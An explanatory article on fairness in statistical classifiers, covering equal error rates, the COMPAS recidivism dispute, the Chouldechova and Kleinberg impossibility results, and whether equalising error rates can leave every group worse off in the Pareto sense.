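# Equal error rates between groups and Pareto efficiency

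## What does it mean to equalise error rates between groups?

Error-rate parity requires a classifier to make mistakes at the same rate in every social group, for instance among women and men, or among Black and white people. A classifier is a rule that sorts people into two classes by predicting something about them. Banks use classifiers to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to decide whom to screen for diabetes, and American courts to help decide which defendants may go home before trial. Much of the confusion about error-rate parity starts with the question of what the error rate is a share of.

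### Errors, scores and thresholds

A classifier either flags a person as having the predicted property or does not, and the person either has the property or does not, so there are four possible outcomes.

| | Not flagged | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Lacks the property | True negative | False positive |
| Has the property | False negative | True positive |

The top row contains the actual negatives, who are the people without the property, and the bottom row contains the actual positives, who have it. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of actual negatives that the rule wrongly flags. The false negative rate (FNR) is the share of actual positives that the rule misses. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of actual positives that the rule correctly flags, which equals one minus the FNR. The base rate is the share of the whole group who are actual positives.

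Both error rates are fractions of a row total in the table. It is easy to use a column total by mistake, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* does when it defines the FPR as the wrongly flagged people out of everyone whom the algorithm predicts to have the trait. That fraction is a valid statistic, but it is not the FPR. It equals one minus the positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of flagged people who really have the trait. The difference matters because the two fractions rank Black and white defendants in opposite orders in the court data below.

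Most classifiers estimate how likely a person is to have the property, and flag everyone whose score is above a threshold. The best threshold depends on how bad each kind of error is. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) shows this for bail. If detaining one person does as much harm as some fraction *c* of a violent crime, detention does more good than harm exactly when the defendant's risk exceeds *c*. Lowering the threshold flags more people, which raises the FPR and lowers the FNR. The ROC (receiver operating characteristic) curve shows the FPR on the horizontal axis and the TPR on the vertical axis for every threshold, from the corner where the rule flags nobody to the corner where it flags everybody. Each group has its own curve, because the same information may separate positives from negatives better in one group than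 in another.

Calibration is a property of the score itself and does not depend on the choice of threshold. A score is calibrated between groups if people with the same score have the property at the same rate in each group. For example, Black and white defendants with a score of 8 would be equally likely to face a new arrest. A stricter version also requires the score to equal that rate, so that 30% of people with a score of 0.3 have the property.

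### The three constraints

The best-known version of error-rate parity, "equalized odds", comes from computer science. Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016). It requires every group to have the same FPR and the same FNR, which puts all groups at the same point on the ROC plot. The same paper also proposed a weaker constraint, "equal opportunity", which requires only an equal TPR, and therefore an equal FNR. In its lending example, where repayment is the predicted property, people who would repay a loan must have the same chance of getting one whatever their group. The constraint doesn't apply to people who would default. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call an equal FPR "predictive equality". In their bail setting, it means that among defendants who would commit no violent crime if released, the same share of each racial group is jailed.

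Equal opportunity and predictive equality constrain opposite errors, but they rest on much the same idea, that people who merit the good outcome should have the same chance of it in every group. In lending, the people who merit it are the actual positives, because the flag brings a benefit, while in bail the people who merit release are the actual negatives, because the flag brings a burden. "Predictive equality" is easy to confuse with "predictive parity", which means an equal PPV and is not a form of error-rate parity.

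Hardt and colleagues offered equalised odds as an alternative to demographic parity, under which the rule must flag the same share of every group. A perfect predictor violates demographic parity whenever base rates differ, because it flags exactly the people who have the property, but it always satisfies equalised odds. Hardt and colleagues also argue that equalised odds improves incentives, because it moves the burden of poor prediction from the badly predicted group to the decision maker, who can reduce it by gathering better data. But they note that a constant predictor also satisfies the constraint. A rule that flags nobody passes, with an FPR of zero and an FNR of 100% in every group, because the constraint requires only that error rates be equal across groups, not that they be low.

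### The COMPAS dispute

Error-rate parity became a public issue through COMPAS, a risk score that Northpointe (now Equivant) sells to American courts. COMPAS rates defendants from 1 to 10 on their likelihood of reoffending and does not use race as an input. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and checked who was arrested again within two years. It treated anyone who scored 5 or higher as flagged. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* gives the full counts.

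| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, not flagged | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, not flagged | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| **FPR** | 44.9% | 23.5% |
| **FNR** | 28.0% | 47.7% |
| **PPV** | 63% | 59% |
| **Base rate** | 51% | 39% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, then, Black defendants were almost twice as likely as white ones to carry a flag, and among those with a new arrest the white defendants were much more likely to have escaped one. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against Black people. (Divide by flagged people instead, as the encyclopedia's definition would have it, and the "false positive rate" comes out at 37% for Black and 41% for white defendants.)

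Northpointe answered that COMPAS satisfies predictive parity, meaning that about the same share of the people it flags reoffend in both groups. Outside researchers added that the scores are calibrated. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, checked both claims against the same data and found them approximately right, but also found ProPublica's error gaps, so nobody had the arithmetic wrong. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica attributed the disagreement to standpoint, since a judge wants to know how far to trust a flag, while a defendant who will not reoffend wants to know the chance of getting one anyway.

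Much later work relies on ProPublica's data, which has drawn two main complaints. Northpointe objected that grouping medium scores with high ones inflates the FPR. It does, but the gap remains when only high scores count. When ProPublica counted only scores of 8 and above, Black defendants were three times as likely as white defendants to be falsely flagged, a wider ratio than before. The second complaint is more serious. Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that among people with less than two years of follow-up, ProPublica had dropped those without a new arrest but kept 998 who had one. Correcting this lowers the base rates from 51% and 39% to 43% and 30%, and the PPVs to 55% and 49%, but leaves the error gaps almost unchanged. The FPRs stay the same because the extra people were all actual positives, and the FPR counts only actual negatives. The FNRs hardly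 change because the extra people had much the same scores as the other rearrested defendants.

### Why one threshold gives unequal rates

A score can mean the same thing in both groups and still produce very different error rates. The philosopher Robert Long illustrates this in *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) with an example that does not involve race or crime. The organisers of a caving trip must exclude people over six feet tall, for whom the cave is dangerous, but they know only the length of each person's stride. Stride predicts height equally well for both sexes, so a man and a woman with a stride of 160 each have an 80% chance of being too tall. The organisers exclude everyone with a stride of 160 or above. They wrongly exclude 20 of the 100 women who would have fitted, an FPR of 20%, and 40 of the 80 men who would have fitted, an FPR of 50%.

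The procedure does not overestimate men's height. Men have longer strides on average, so more of them land above the line and more are mistakenly excluded, which raises the numerator of their error rate. Fewer men are short enough for the cave, which lowers the denominator.

An invented example shows both kinds of error. Suppose a calibrated score takes only two values, 60% and 10%, and the rule flags everyone at 60%. One group has 100 people at each value. In that group, 40 flagged members and 90 unflagged members lack the property, so its FPR is 40 out of 130, or 31%. A second group has 50 people at 60% and 150 at 10%, so its FPR is 20 out of 155, or 13%. But the second group has a higher rate of misses, at 15 out of 45 (33%) compared with 10 out of 70 (14%) in the first. COMPAS shows the same pattern. Two people with the same score get the same treatment and run the same risk of error,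 regardless of group. The groups differ only in how many of their members have each score.

To equalise the FPRs with such a score, the decision maker has to use different thresholds for different groups. Long points out that in the caving case, there must be stride lengths at which the organisers exclude a woman and admit a man who is equally likely to be too tall. Corbett-Davies and colleagues prove the corresponding result for bail. The rule that does the most good overall, weighing crimes prevented against the cost of detention, applies one threshold to everybody. Under an equal-FPR constraint, the best rule generally applies a separate threshold to each group. For example, it might detain white defendants who score above 4 but Black defendants only if they score above 6.

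### The impossibility results

Two papers turned this observation into theorems. Chouldechova's rests on a short identity. Take a group of *N* people with base rate *p*. The rule catches *p*(1 − FNR)*N* of them. By the definition of PPV, every true positive comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives. Multiply the two, divide by the (1 − *p*)*N* actual negatives, and the result is

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

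If two groups have the same PPV and FNR but different *p*, their FPRs must differ. With ProPublica's base rates of 51% and 39%, a tool with a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40% in both groups would have FPRs of about 42% and 26%. Improving the tool cannot remove this gap unless it eliminates all errors.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, apply their conditions directly to the scores, without a threshold. They require calibration in the strict sense and two kinds of balance. Actual negatives should have the same average score in both groups, which corresponds to an equal FPR, and actual positives should too, which corresponds to an equal FNR. All three conditions can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal.

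Strict calibration makes the average score in a group equal to its base rate *p*. If actual negatives have an average score of *x* and actual positives have an average score of *y*, then *p* = (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*, or *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). Balance requires *x* and *y* to be the same in both groups, so *p* must be the same too, unless prediction is perfect (*x* = 0 and *y* = 1). Kleinberg and colleagues also show that scores that nearly satisfy all three conditions need nearly perfect prediction or nearly equal base rates. This applies to human judges as much as to software.

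Later work has mostly refined the earlier results. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) treats the total imbalance of a calibrated score as fixed, so any imbalance removed from the negative class reappears in the positive class. It also finds that the conflict between calibration and balance depends on the outcome being yes or no. When the outcome is a quantity, the two can sometimes coexist even though group averages differ. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), a review of this literature, equal error rates conflict even with a weaker form of calibration.

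A calibrated score with a single threshold can still give equal error rates. Long writes as if the group with the higher base rate must always have the higher FPR, which is too strong. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, derive the exact conditions under which the error rates are equal at a given threshold that ignores group membership. For example, suppose one group has a base rate of 50%, with half its members scoring 80% and half scoring 20%. Another has a base rate of 30%, with 38% of its members scoring about 63% and the rest about 10%. The scores are calibrated in both groups, and with a threshold of 50%, both have an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 20%. This is consistent with both theorems, because the PPVs differ (80% against 63%) and so do the average scores of the actual negatives. Reich and Vijaykumar report that their method, which changes the score,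 removes the error gaps on the COMPAS data and keeps the calibration.

The escape works in the small case because the scores are distributed oddly, with the two groups alternating as the score rises. Camp (2025), in *Algorithmic fairness with monotone likelihood ratios*, shows that under two conditions, the group with the higher base rate has the higher FPR and the lower FNR at every threshold except those that flag nobody or everybody. The first condition is that a higher score always goes with a higher frequency of the property. The second, called a monotone likelihood ratio, is that the higher the score, the more common it is in one group relative to the other.

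Camp also gives a lower bound on the gaps. Either the ratio between the groups' FNRs is at least as large as the ratio of their base rates, or the ratio between their FPRs is at least as large as the ratio of their shares of actual negatives, or both. For ProPublica's data, those minimums are about 1.31 for the FNR and 1.25 for the FPR, and the observed ratios of 1.7 and 1.9 are both higher. Camp notes that some widely used fairness software advises users to accept a model only if such ratios lie between 80% and 125%. With base rates like these, a calibrated score of the regular kind has almost no room to meet that standard, however carefully it is built.

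### From theorem to statute

Lawmakers have still tried to require equal error rates. As introduced, the Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) would have barred courts from using any pretrial risk algorithm until someone had shown it to be "free of bias". To meet that standard, the algorithm had to "predict successfully at the same rate" for protected classes and for everyone else, and its rate of error had to be balanced between them. The bill did not define either phrase. If the first means an equal PPV and the second means equalised odds, the bill required a combination that Chouldechova had ruled out for any imperfect tool used on groups with different base rates.

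The bill became law without this requirement. Opponents had asked in committee whether it would stall reforms that rely on such tools to release people who cannot afford bail. The sponsor, Greg Chaney, told MuckRock, for the article *Idaho legislators approve law requiring transparency for risk assessment tools*, that if removing bias was too much of a restriction on the tools, then "maybe that's what needs to happen". The law opens the tools' data and design to public inspection, and the governor signed it on 28 March 2019, according to the Idaho Legislature's record. Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues (2023) write in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the bill never passed, but only its original requirement failed. When the Idaho Supreme Court approved two pretrial tools in November 2024, in the order *In Re* (2024), it asked for local validation every five years and did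 not mention equal error rates.

If the clause had become law, courts would have had to change the scores, set different thresholds for each group or give up the tools, and each of these changes moves people from one cell of the table to another. In the caving example, the organisers could close the gap by excluding women at shorter strides. More women of ordinary height would then lose their place, a few more tall women would stay out of danger, and the men would gain nothing. Or the organisers could admit men with longer strides, which would benefit those who fit and endanger those who do not. Some critics of error-rate parity even argue that it can leave every group worse off. Whether or not they are right, equalising error rates has drawbacks when base rates differ, and the question is what they are and who bears them.

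## What counts as making a group worse off?

One rule Pareto dominates another if it is better for someone and worse for no one. It strongly dominates the other if it is better for everyone. A rule is Pareto efficient if no available rule dominates it, and the efficient rules form the Pareto frontier. This test appeals to critics of error-rate parity because nobody has to weigh one group's gain against another's loss. If an equal-rate rule is dominated, it looks hard to defend, even to people who care a lot about equality.

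Definitions vary slightly between papers. In *What is Fair?*, Balashankar, Lees and colleagues (2019) count a rule as efficient unless another does better for every group. By that standard, a rule that is right for 60% of women and 70% of men is efficient even if the designer could switch to one that is right for 80% of women and the same 70% of men. Efficiency also depends on which rules are available. *Fair Policy Targeting* (2020) shows that restricting the class of rules can lead to dominated allocations, and warns that fairness constraints can harm both groups in this way.

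The bigger problem is that researchers use at least five standards for "better" and "worse", and a rule can pass one and fail another.

| Standard | Another available rule dominates if |
|---|---|
| Expected harm to groups | it lowers expected harm in some group and raises it in none |
| Error rates alone | it lowers the FPR or FNR in some group and raises neither rate in any group |
| Individuals | it lowers the harm to some person and raises it for no one, judged either before or after the outcome is known |
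| Objectives | it is more accurate with no larger gap, or has a smaller gap and is no less accurate |
| Stakeholders | some stakeholder prefers it and none prefers the old rule |

### Expected harm

Suppose a false positive does harm *c*FP and a false negative does harm *c*FN. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, the rule makes (1 − *p*)*N* × FPR false positives and *pN* × FNR false negatives. Adding up the harm and dividing by *N* gives

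expected harm = *c*FP × (1 − *p*) × FPR + *c*FN × *p* × FNR.

If both costs are 1, this is the share of the group that the rule gets wrong. Balashankar and colleagues compare groups by this share. In their synthetic example, the most accurate rule with equal accuracy in both groups is right 60% of the time, while another rule is right 71% of the time in one group and 63% in the other. *Algorithm Design* (Liang, Lu and Mu, 2021) uses the same kind of average but allows any costs. *Fairness-informed Pareto Optimization* (Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel, 2026) compares groups by the loss function used to train the model, which may be a poor proxy for harm to people.

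The costs also determine the best threshold. Flagging a person with risk *r* does an expected harm of *c*FP(1 − *r*), because the person lacks the property with probability 1 − *r*. Leaving the person unflagged does an expected harm of *c*FN*r*. Flagging is therefore better when *c*FN*r* > *c*FP(1 − *r*), or

*r* > *c*FP / (*c*FP + *c*FN).

The threshold is 50% if the two errors are equally bad, and 20% if a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. For diabetes screening, Corbett-Davies and colleagues show in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that the threshold is the cost of the test divided by the benefit of early treatment. If treatment is worth 50 times the cost of the test, everyone with a risk above 2% should be tested. This is the same formula, since a missed patient loses the benefit of treatment but saves the cost of the test.

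The threshold that minimises expected harm does not depend on the base rate, so the same threshold is best for every group if the risk estimates are accurate, each type of error does the same harm to everyone and there is no capacity limit. The amount of expected harm does depend on the base rate, so equalised odds does not make it equal across groups. For example, if two groups both have an FPR of 20% and an FNR of 40%, and every error counts as 1 unit of harm, expected harm per person is 0.30 in a group with a base rate of 50% and 0.24 in a group with a base rate of 20%.

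### When an error is a benefit

The error rates alone do not reveal the costs, or even whether an error hurts the person it happens to.

| Setting | False positive | False negative |
|---|---|---|
| Bail | A harmless defendant goes to jail | A dangerous defendant goes home |
| Diabetes screening | A healthy person takes a needless test | A sick person goes untreated |
| Lending | A person who will default gets a loan | A person who would repay gets no loan |

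A needless detention is a burden on the defendant. An undeserved loan may benefit the borrower, who gets the money, or harm them, because default can ruin their credit. A false negative in bail benefits the defendant and harms the victim of the later crime. If only defendants count, *c*FN is negative, the threshold formula no longer applies, and the least harmful rule is to detain nobody. Detention can be justified only by preventing harm to other people, who may or may not belong to the defendant's group.

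Hu and Chen (2019), in *Fair Classification and Social Welfare*, measure a group's welfare by the share of its members who receive the favourable label, such as approval for a loan, whether or not they deserve it. They prove that tightening a fairness constraint can lower this share in both groups. That is a real loss if loans are good for everyone who gets them. But by this measure, a lender that stopped making loans that ruin borrowers would also make both groups "worse off", and approving every applicant would be best for every group.

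Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, avoid the problem by assigning a separate value to each of the four combinations of decision and outcome. They point out that the usual error metrics implicitly treat a positive decision as equally good or bad for actual positives and actual negatives. This is wrong for a medical treatment with severe side effects, which helps the sick and harms the healthy. For comparing rules within one group, the four values reduce to the two losses above: *c*FP, what an actual negative loses by being flagged, and *c*FN, what an actual positive loses by not being flagged. The rest of the group's welfare depends only on its base rate, which is the same under every rule.

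### One rule, several verdicts

An invented example shows how far the standards can differ. Two groups have 100 members each, the score is calibrated, and each error of either kind does a harm of 1. Group A has 25 people with a risk of 80%, 45 with a risk of 60% and 30 with a risk of 10%. Group B has 10 people at 80%, 10 at 40% and 80 at 10%. The least harmful rule flags everyone with a risk above 50%. The most accurate rule with equal false positive rates flags only the people at 80% in group A, but flags the people at both 80% and 40% in group B.

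| | One threshold | Equal FPRs |
|---|---|---|
| **FPR** (A, B) | 46%, 2.5% | 10%, 10% |
| **FNR** (A, B) | 6%, 60% | 60%, 40% |
| **Errors per 100 people** (A, B) | 26, 14 | 35, 16 |
| **Overall accuracy** | 80% | 74.5% |

Both groups suffer more errors under the equal-FPR rule than under the single threshold, so the single threshold strongly dominates it in expected harm. The equal-FPR rule also widens the gap in expected harm between the groups, from 12 errors per 100 people to 19. Even someone who cared only about equality would therefore have to choose between equalizing false positive rates and equalizing expected harm.

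If only error rates count, neither rule dominates the other. The equal-FPR rule lowers the FPR in group A and the FNR in group B, but raises the other two rates. Few rules fail this standard, because moving a threshold along a group's ROC curve always trades one error rate against the other. The only rules that fail are those that waste information, such as by ignoring part of the score or deciding some cases at random when the score could decide them better. In this example, even a rule that flags nobody passes, because every rule that flags anyone produces some false positives.

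One advantage of the standard is that people can apply it without agreeing on how much harm each kind of error does. If one rule dominates another on error rates, it also dominates on expected harm, as long as both kinds of error do some harm. But a rule can dominate on expected harm without dominating on error rates, as the example shows.

### Individuals and averages

We can also compare expected harm person by person, before anyone knows the outcomes. Switching to equal FPRs changes the treatment of 55 people. The 45 members of group A at 60% lose their flag, and the ten members of group B at 40% gain one. Expected harm rises from 0.4 to 0.6 for each of them. Nobody's prospects improve, so the single threshold dominates here too.

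Once the outcomes are known, neither rule dominates. The switch helps the 18 of the 45 people in group A who turn out to lack the property and are no longer flagged, and the four of the ten in group B who turn out to have it and are now flagged. It hurts the other 33 people. With hindsight, almost every rule is efficient, because people with the same score include both actual positives and actual negatives, and any change in their treatment helps some and hurts others. Hindsight is therefore a poor guide to choosing a rule, since the decision maker has only the score.

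Corbett-Davies and colleagues use the earlier viewpoint in their diabetes example, which concerns equal screening rates rather than equal error rates. If doctors screen every American with at least a 1.5% risk of diabetes, they test 81% of Asian Americans and 69% of white Americans. Raising the threshold to 2.2% for Asian Americans and lowering it to 1% for white Americans would bring both shares to 75%. Asian Americans with risks between 1.5% and 2.2% would then miss a worthwhile test, and white Americans with risks between 1% and 1.5% would take one that isn't worthwhile. Given what was known about their risk, everyone affected would be worse off, although some of the Asian Americans who missed the test would not have had diabetes.

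In both of these cases, everyone affected loses. In others, a group's average can improve while some of its members do worse. If a new rule lowers expected harm by 0.2 each for ten people in a group and raises it by 0.1 each for five others, the group gains on average, but the five have a complaint that the average doesn't show. Wilms and Heitz find an extreme case in which fairness depends on group averages and the best compromise between fairness and the decision maker's interests can be to accept the people in a group who are *least* likely to succeed and reject the rest. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (Baumann, 2025) also reports cases in which constraints meant to improve fairness leave certain subgroups significantly worse off. So some people may be worse off even when no group is worse off on average.

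### Accuracy and the gap as objectives

Much of the computer science literature applies Pareto efficiency to objectives instead of people. In *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off*, Sakata and Fukuchi (2026) define the gap between groups as the difference in the share of each group that gets a positive prediction. One classifier dominates another if it is at least as accurate and its gap is no larger, with a strict improvement in at least one of the two. To find a point on the Pareto frontier, they set a limit on the gap and take the most accurate classifier within it. *A Theoretical Approach to Characterize the Accuracy-Fairness Trade-off Pareto Frontier* (2023) does the same for equalised odds, and its frontier runs from the most accurate classifier to one that is completely fair. *Bayes-Optimal Fair Classification with Linear Disparity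 Constraints via Pre-, In-, and Post-processing* (2024) notes that a tighter limit on the gap can never raise accuracy, because it only removes classifiers from the set to choose from.

The most accurate equal-rate rule is always on this frontier. Its gap is already zero, so another rule could dominate it only by also having no gap and being more accurate, which is impossible by definition. This result doesn't depend on how any group fares. In the example, the equal-FPR rule is efficient in this sense even though both groups would prefer the single threshold.

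*Pareto Efficient Fairness in Supervised Learning* (2021) uses "Pareto efficient fairness" for a trade-off between a model's loss and its violation of a fairness constraint. Balashankar and colleagues use almost the same phrase for a trade-off between the accuracies of different groups. The equal-FPR rule is Pareto efficient in the first sense, with accuracy as the measure of loss, but not in the second.

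The two frontiers share a point. Tanji and colleagues note that minimising the average loss over the whole population always gives a result that is efficient for the groups, because the average is a weighted sum of the groups' losses and would fall if one group could be made better off without harming the others. When harm means the number of errors, the most accurate rule overall is therefore efficient in both senses. The frontiers can differ once the designer gives up accuracy to narrow the gap between the groups.

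In Liang and colleagues' ordering, one rule dominates another only if it has no higher error in either group and no larger gap between the groups' errors. Fewer rules are dominated in this ordering than in a comparison of group outcomes alone. For instance, a designer could leave group A with its 26 errors and deliberately raise group B's from 14 to 26. That would hurt group B and help nobody, but it would close the gap, and no other rule would dominate it. Liang and colleagues do not recommend such a choice, but they want the ordering to cover a wide range of views, and they cite an experiment in which 31% of subjects had preferences that favour equality even at a loss to everyone. *The Statistical Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Fallah, Jordan and Ulichney, 2025) adopts the same ordering and interprets each group's error as a loss per person. The equal-FPR rule is dominated even in this ordering,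 because it raises both groups' errors and widens the gap between them.

### Stakeholders who disagree

People often disagree about how bad each kind of error is, and whether one rule dominates another can then depend on whose view counts. Suppose one person thinks a false positive is twice as bad as a miss, and another thinks the reverse. If the lesser error counts as 1, the first person puts the total harm in the example at 64 under the equal-FPR rule and 65 under the single threshold, while the second puts it at 89 and 55. Each prefers a different rule, so neither rule dominates. A third rule flags everyone at 80% and five people, chosen by lot, from group A's 45 at 60%. On average, it lowers the first person's total from 64 to 57 and the second's from 89 to 87, so it dominates the equal-FPR rule. It doesn't dominate the single threshold, which the second person still likes best.

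Corbett-Davies and colleagues define dominance in college admissions by the preferences of the admissions committee. Its members disagree about how to balance academic preparation against diversity, but they all want more of both. In the paper's theorem about families of utility functions, a policy is "strongly Pareto dominated" if a single alternative is better by every member's standards. This does not imply that every group of applicants is worse off under the dominated policy. If the college fills all its places under both policies, an alternative that admits more people from the group the committee wants to help must admit fewer from the others, so some applicants would lose their places even though the whole committee prefers the alternative.

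## How can equal error rates leave every group worse off?

The easiest way to equalise both error rates is to ignore all differences between people. Flagging nobody or flagging everybody does this. If a clinic tosses a coin to decide whether to test each patient for a disease, both rates are 50% in every group. A biased coin that lands heads with probability *q* gives an FPR of *q* and an FNR of 1 − *q*, so these rules form the diagonal of the ROC plot. Hardt and colleagues mention such rules but set them aside, because the aim is to find a good rule with equal error rates. But even the best rule with equal error rates can be worse for every group than a single threshold.

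Suppose a clinic serves two groups and knows each patient's risk of having the disease.

| Risk | People in group A | People in group B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 480 | 900 |
| 5% | 0 | 100 |
| 20% | 200 | 100 |
| 50% | 320 | 100 |
| **Total** | 1,000 | 1,200 |

A missed case does 9 units of harm and a needless test does 1, so testing someone is worthwhile if their risk of being sick is above 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Group A has 200 sick people and 800 healthy ones, and group B has 75 and 1,125. Testing nobody does 1,800 units of harm in A and 675 in B. Testing everybody does 800 in A and 1,125 in B, and deciding each test by coin toss does an average of 1,300 in A and 900 in B. If the clinic tests everyone whose risk is above 10%, harm falls to 320 in A, all from needless tests, and to 175 in B, from 130 needless tests and five missed cases.

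### Why no constraint can help any group

Suppose that the clinic may use group membership to decide whom to test, that it has enough tests for everyone, and that testing one person doesn't affect anyone else. The harm in each group then depends only on how the clinic treats that group. Let *d*A and *d*B be the rules for groups A and B, and *H*A(*d*A) and *H*B(*d*B) the harm they do. The clinic can combine any *d*A with any *d*B, so it can find the least harmful rule for each group separately, *m*A for group A and *m*B for group B.

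A constraint such as an equal FPR excludes some combinations and adds none. Every remaining combination does at least *H*A(*m*A) of harm in A and *H*B(*m*B) in B, because those are the minimums over all rules. So no constraint can make either group better off than it is under *m*A and *m*B. If the constraint excludes every combination that is least harmful in both groups, each remaining combination is worse for at least one group and better for neither, so it is Pareto dominated by *m*A and *m*B.

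The proof does not depend on the constraint being about error rates, so it also applies to a quota or to an arbitrary restriction such as a ban on testing on Tuesdays. It holds only if the clinic can combine any rule for A with any rule for B, which a group-blind rule or a capacity limit would prevent.

The same reasoning applies to individuals. Corbett-Davies and colleagues point out that applying the right threshold gives each patient the best decision for that patient's risk, so it is also best for the population. They conclude that in settings like this one, any other policy can only add harm, through needless tests or untreated illness, without a compensating benefit to anyone. This remains true if the harms vary from person to person. The clinic should then test each patient whose own expected benefit is positive, which means the threshold will also vary.

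The assumption most open to challenge is that how the clinic treats one person doesn't affect anyone else. Someone might think that unequal error rates harm the members of group A directly, for instance by lowering their standing in society. If so, *H*A depends on *d*B as well as *d*A, and the proof fails. But the harm would have to come from the inequality itself, since the medical consequences for A don't depend on what happens in B.

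Equalising harm instead of error rates does not avoid the problem. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) shows that no group does better under a rule that gives every group the same harm than under the minimax rule, which minimises the harm to the worst-off group. If every group bears a harm of *h* under the equal-harm rule, the worst-off group bears at most *h* under the minimax rule, and so does every other group. In the paper's illustration, the designer can narrow the gap between two groups up to a point by shifting harm from one to the other. After that, the designer can narrow it further only by making predictions worse for the better-off group, which does not help the other group.

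### The cheapest equal false positive rate

With a single risk threshold of 10%, the clinic needlessly tests 320 of the 800 healthy people in group A, an FPR of 40%, and 130 of the 1,125 in group B, an FPR of 11.6%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues' result on bail decisions implies that, of the many ways to make these rates equal, the least harmful is to use a separate risk threshold for each group.

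Their proof swaps people within a group. Suppose the clinic uses an equal-FPR rule that tests some lower-risk members of a group and leaves out some higher-risk members. It could stop testing some of the lower-risk people and test higher-risk people instead, while keeping the number of healthy people tested the same. A smaller share of the higher-risk people are healthy, so the clinic can add more people than it drops, and it tests more sick people as a result. It can repeat the swap until it tests everyone above some threshold in each group and nobody below it. The same argument works if the law allows the rates to differ by some fixed amount. Sakata and Fukuchi also give group-specific thresholds as the most accurate solution under equal opportunity, which constrains the FNR.

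In the clinic, the common FPR that does the least harm is 20%. To reach it, the clinic stops testing the people in group A who have a 20% risk and starts testing the people in group B who have a 5% risk.

| | One threshold (A, B) | Cheapest equal-FPR rule (A, B) |
|---|---|---|
| **FPR** | 40%, 11.6% | 20%, 20% |
| **FNR** | 0%, 6.7% | 20%, 0% |
| **Needless tests** | 320, 130 | 160, 225 |
| **Missed cases** | 0, 5 | 40, 0 |
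| **Total harm** | 320, 175 | 520, 225 |

Both groups are worse off, and so is each of the 300 people whose treatment changes, given what the clinic knows about their risk. Expected harm rises from 0.8 to 1.8 for someone in group A with a 20% risk, who is no longer tested, and from 0.45 to 0.95 for someone in group B with a 5% risk, who now is. Closing the gap in FPRs also widens the gap in FNRs. Under the single threshold, the clinic missed no cases in A and 6.7% of cases in B, but now it misses 20% in A and none in B.

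An equal-FPR rule does not have to hurt both groups. If the clinic sets the common rate at 40%, group A keeps its best rule and only B is worse off, because the clinic must test 225 people in B who have no risk. Harm in B rises to 450, and total harm is 770 instead of 745. If the clinic sets the common rate at 11.6%, B keeps its best rule, but the clinic can test only 185 of the 320 people in A with a 50% risk, and harm in A rises to about 1,060. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) counts a rule as levelling down whether it makes every group worse off or only the better-off groups.

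The equal-FPR rule that minimises total harm tends to leave both groups worse off. At a group's best threshold, a test's benefits exactly equal its drawbacks for a person on the borderline, so moving the threshold slightly does the group almost no harm. The same move lets the other group, which is still some way from its own best threshold, get closer to it and gain noticeably. A decision maker who minimises total harm will therefore move both groups away from their best thresholds. This always happens if risk varies smoothly within each group and the best FPRs differ, and the two thresholds end up on opposite sides of the level that is best for everyone. The 2018 version of *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, by Corbett-Davies and colleagues, describes the result as misclassification in both directions, since the rule treats some safe people in one group as risky and some risky people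 in the other as safe.

### Inframarginality

The clinic applied the same standard to everyone, yet its FPR was more than three times as high in group A. Economists know this problem from research on discrimination. One popular way to detect bias is the outcome test, which *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) traces to the economist Gary Becker. The test compares how often decisions turn out well in each group. If minority borrowers repay their loans more often than white borrowers, the bank may be approving only the safest minority applicants.

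The outcome test can give the wrong answer. Suppose a bank lends to everyone with at least a 60% chance of repaying. In one group, half the borrowers have a 60% chance and half have a 90% chance, so 75% repay. In another group, every borrower has a 65% chance, so 65% repay. The outcome test would suggest that the bank held the first group to a higher standard, although it applied the same one to both. *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* (2016) estimated thresholds and distributions of risk together, using 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina, and found that the outcome test could be misleading in practice.

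Whether a decision maker holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people at the margin, who are close to the threshold. Repayment rates and error rates are called inframarginal because they also count people far from the threshold, who would be treated the same under any reasonable standard. In the clinic, 900 healthy people in group B have no risk, so nobody would test them, but they all count in the denominator of B's FPR. If they went to a different clinic, B's FPR would rise from 11.6% to 58% (130 out of 225), which is higher than A's, even though everyone else would be treated the same as before.

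Error rates can differ between groups even when their base rates are equal. Suppose two groups both have a base rate of 30%, and the rule uses a threshold of 50%. In one group, everybody has a 30% risk, so the rule flags no one and the FPR is zero. In the other, half the members have a 60% risk and half have none. For every 100 members, the rule wrongly flags 20 of the 70 true negatives, so the FPR is 29%. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with two simulated populations that have the same average risk but different spreads. The impossibility theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, by contrast, does not apply when base rates are equal.

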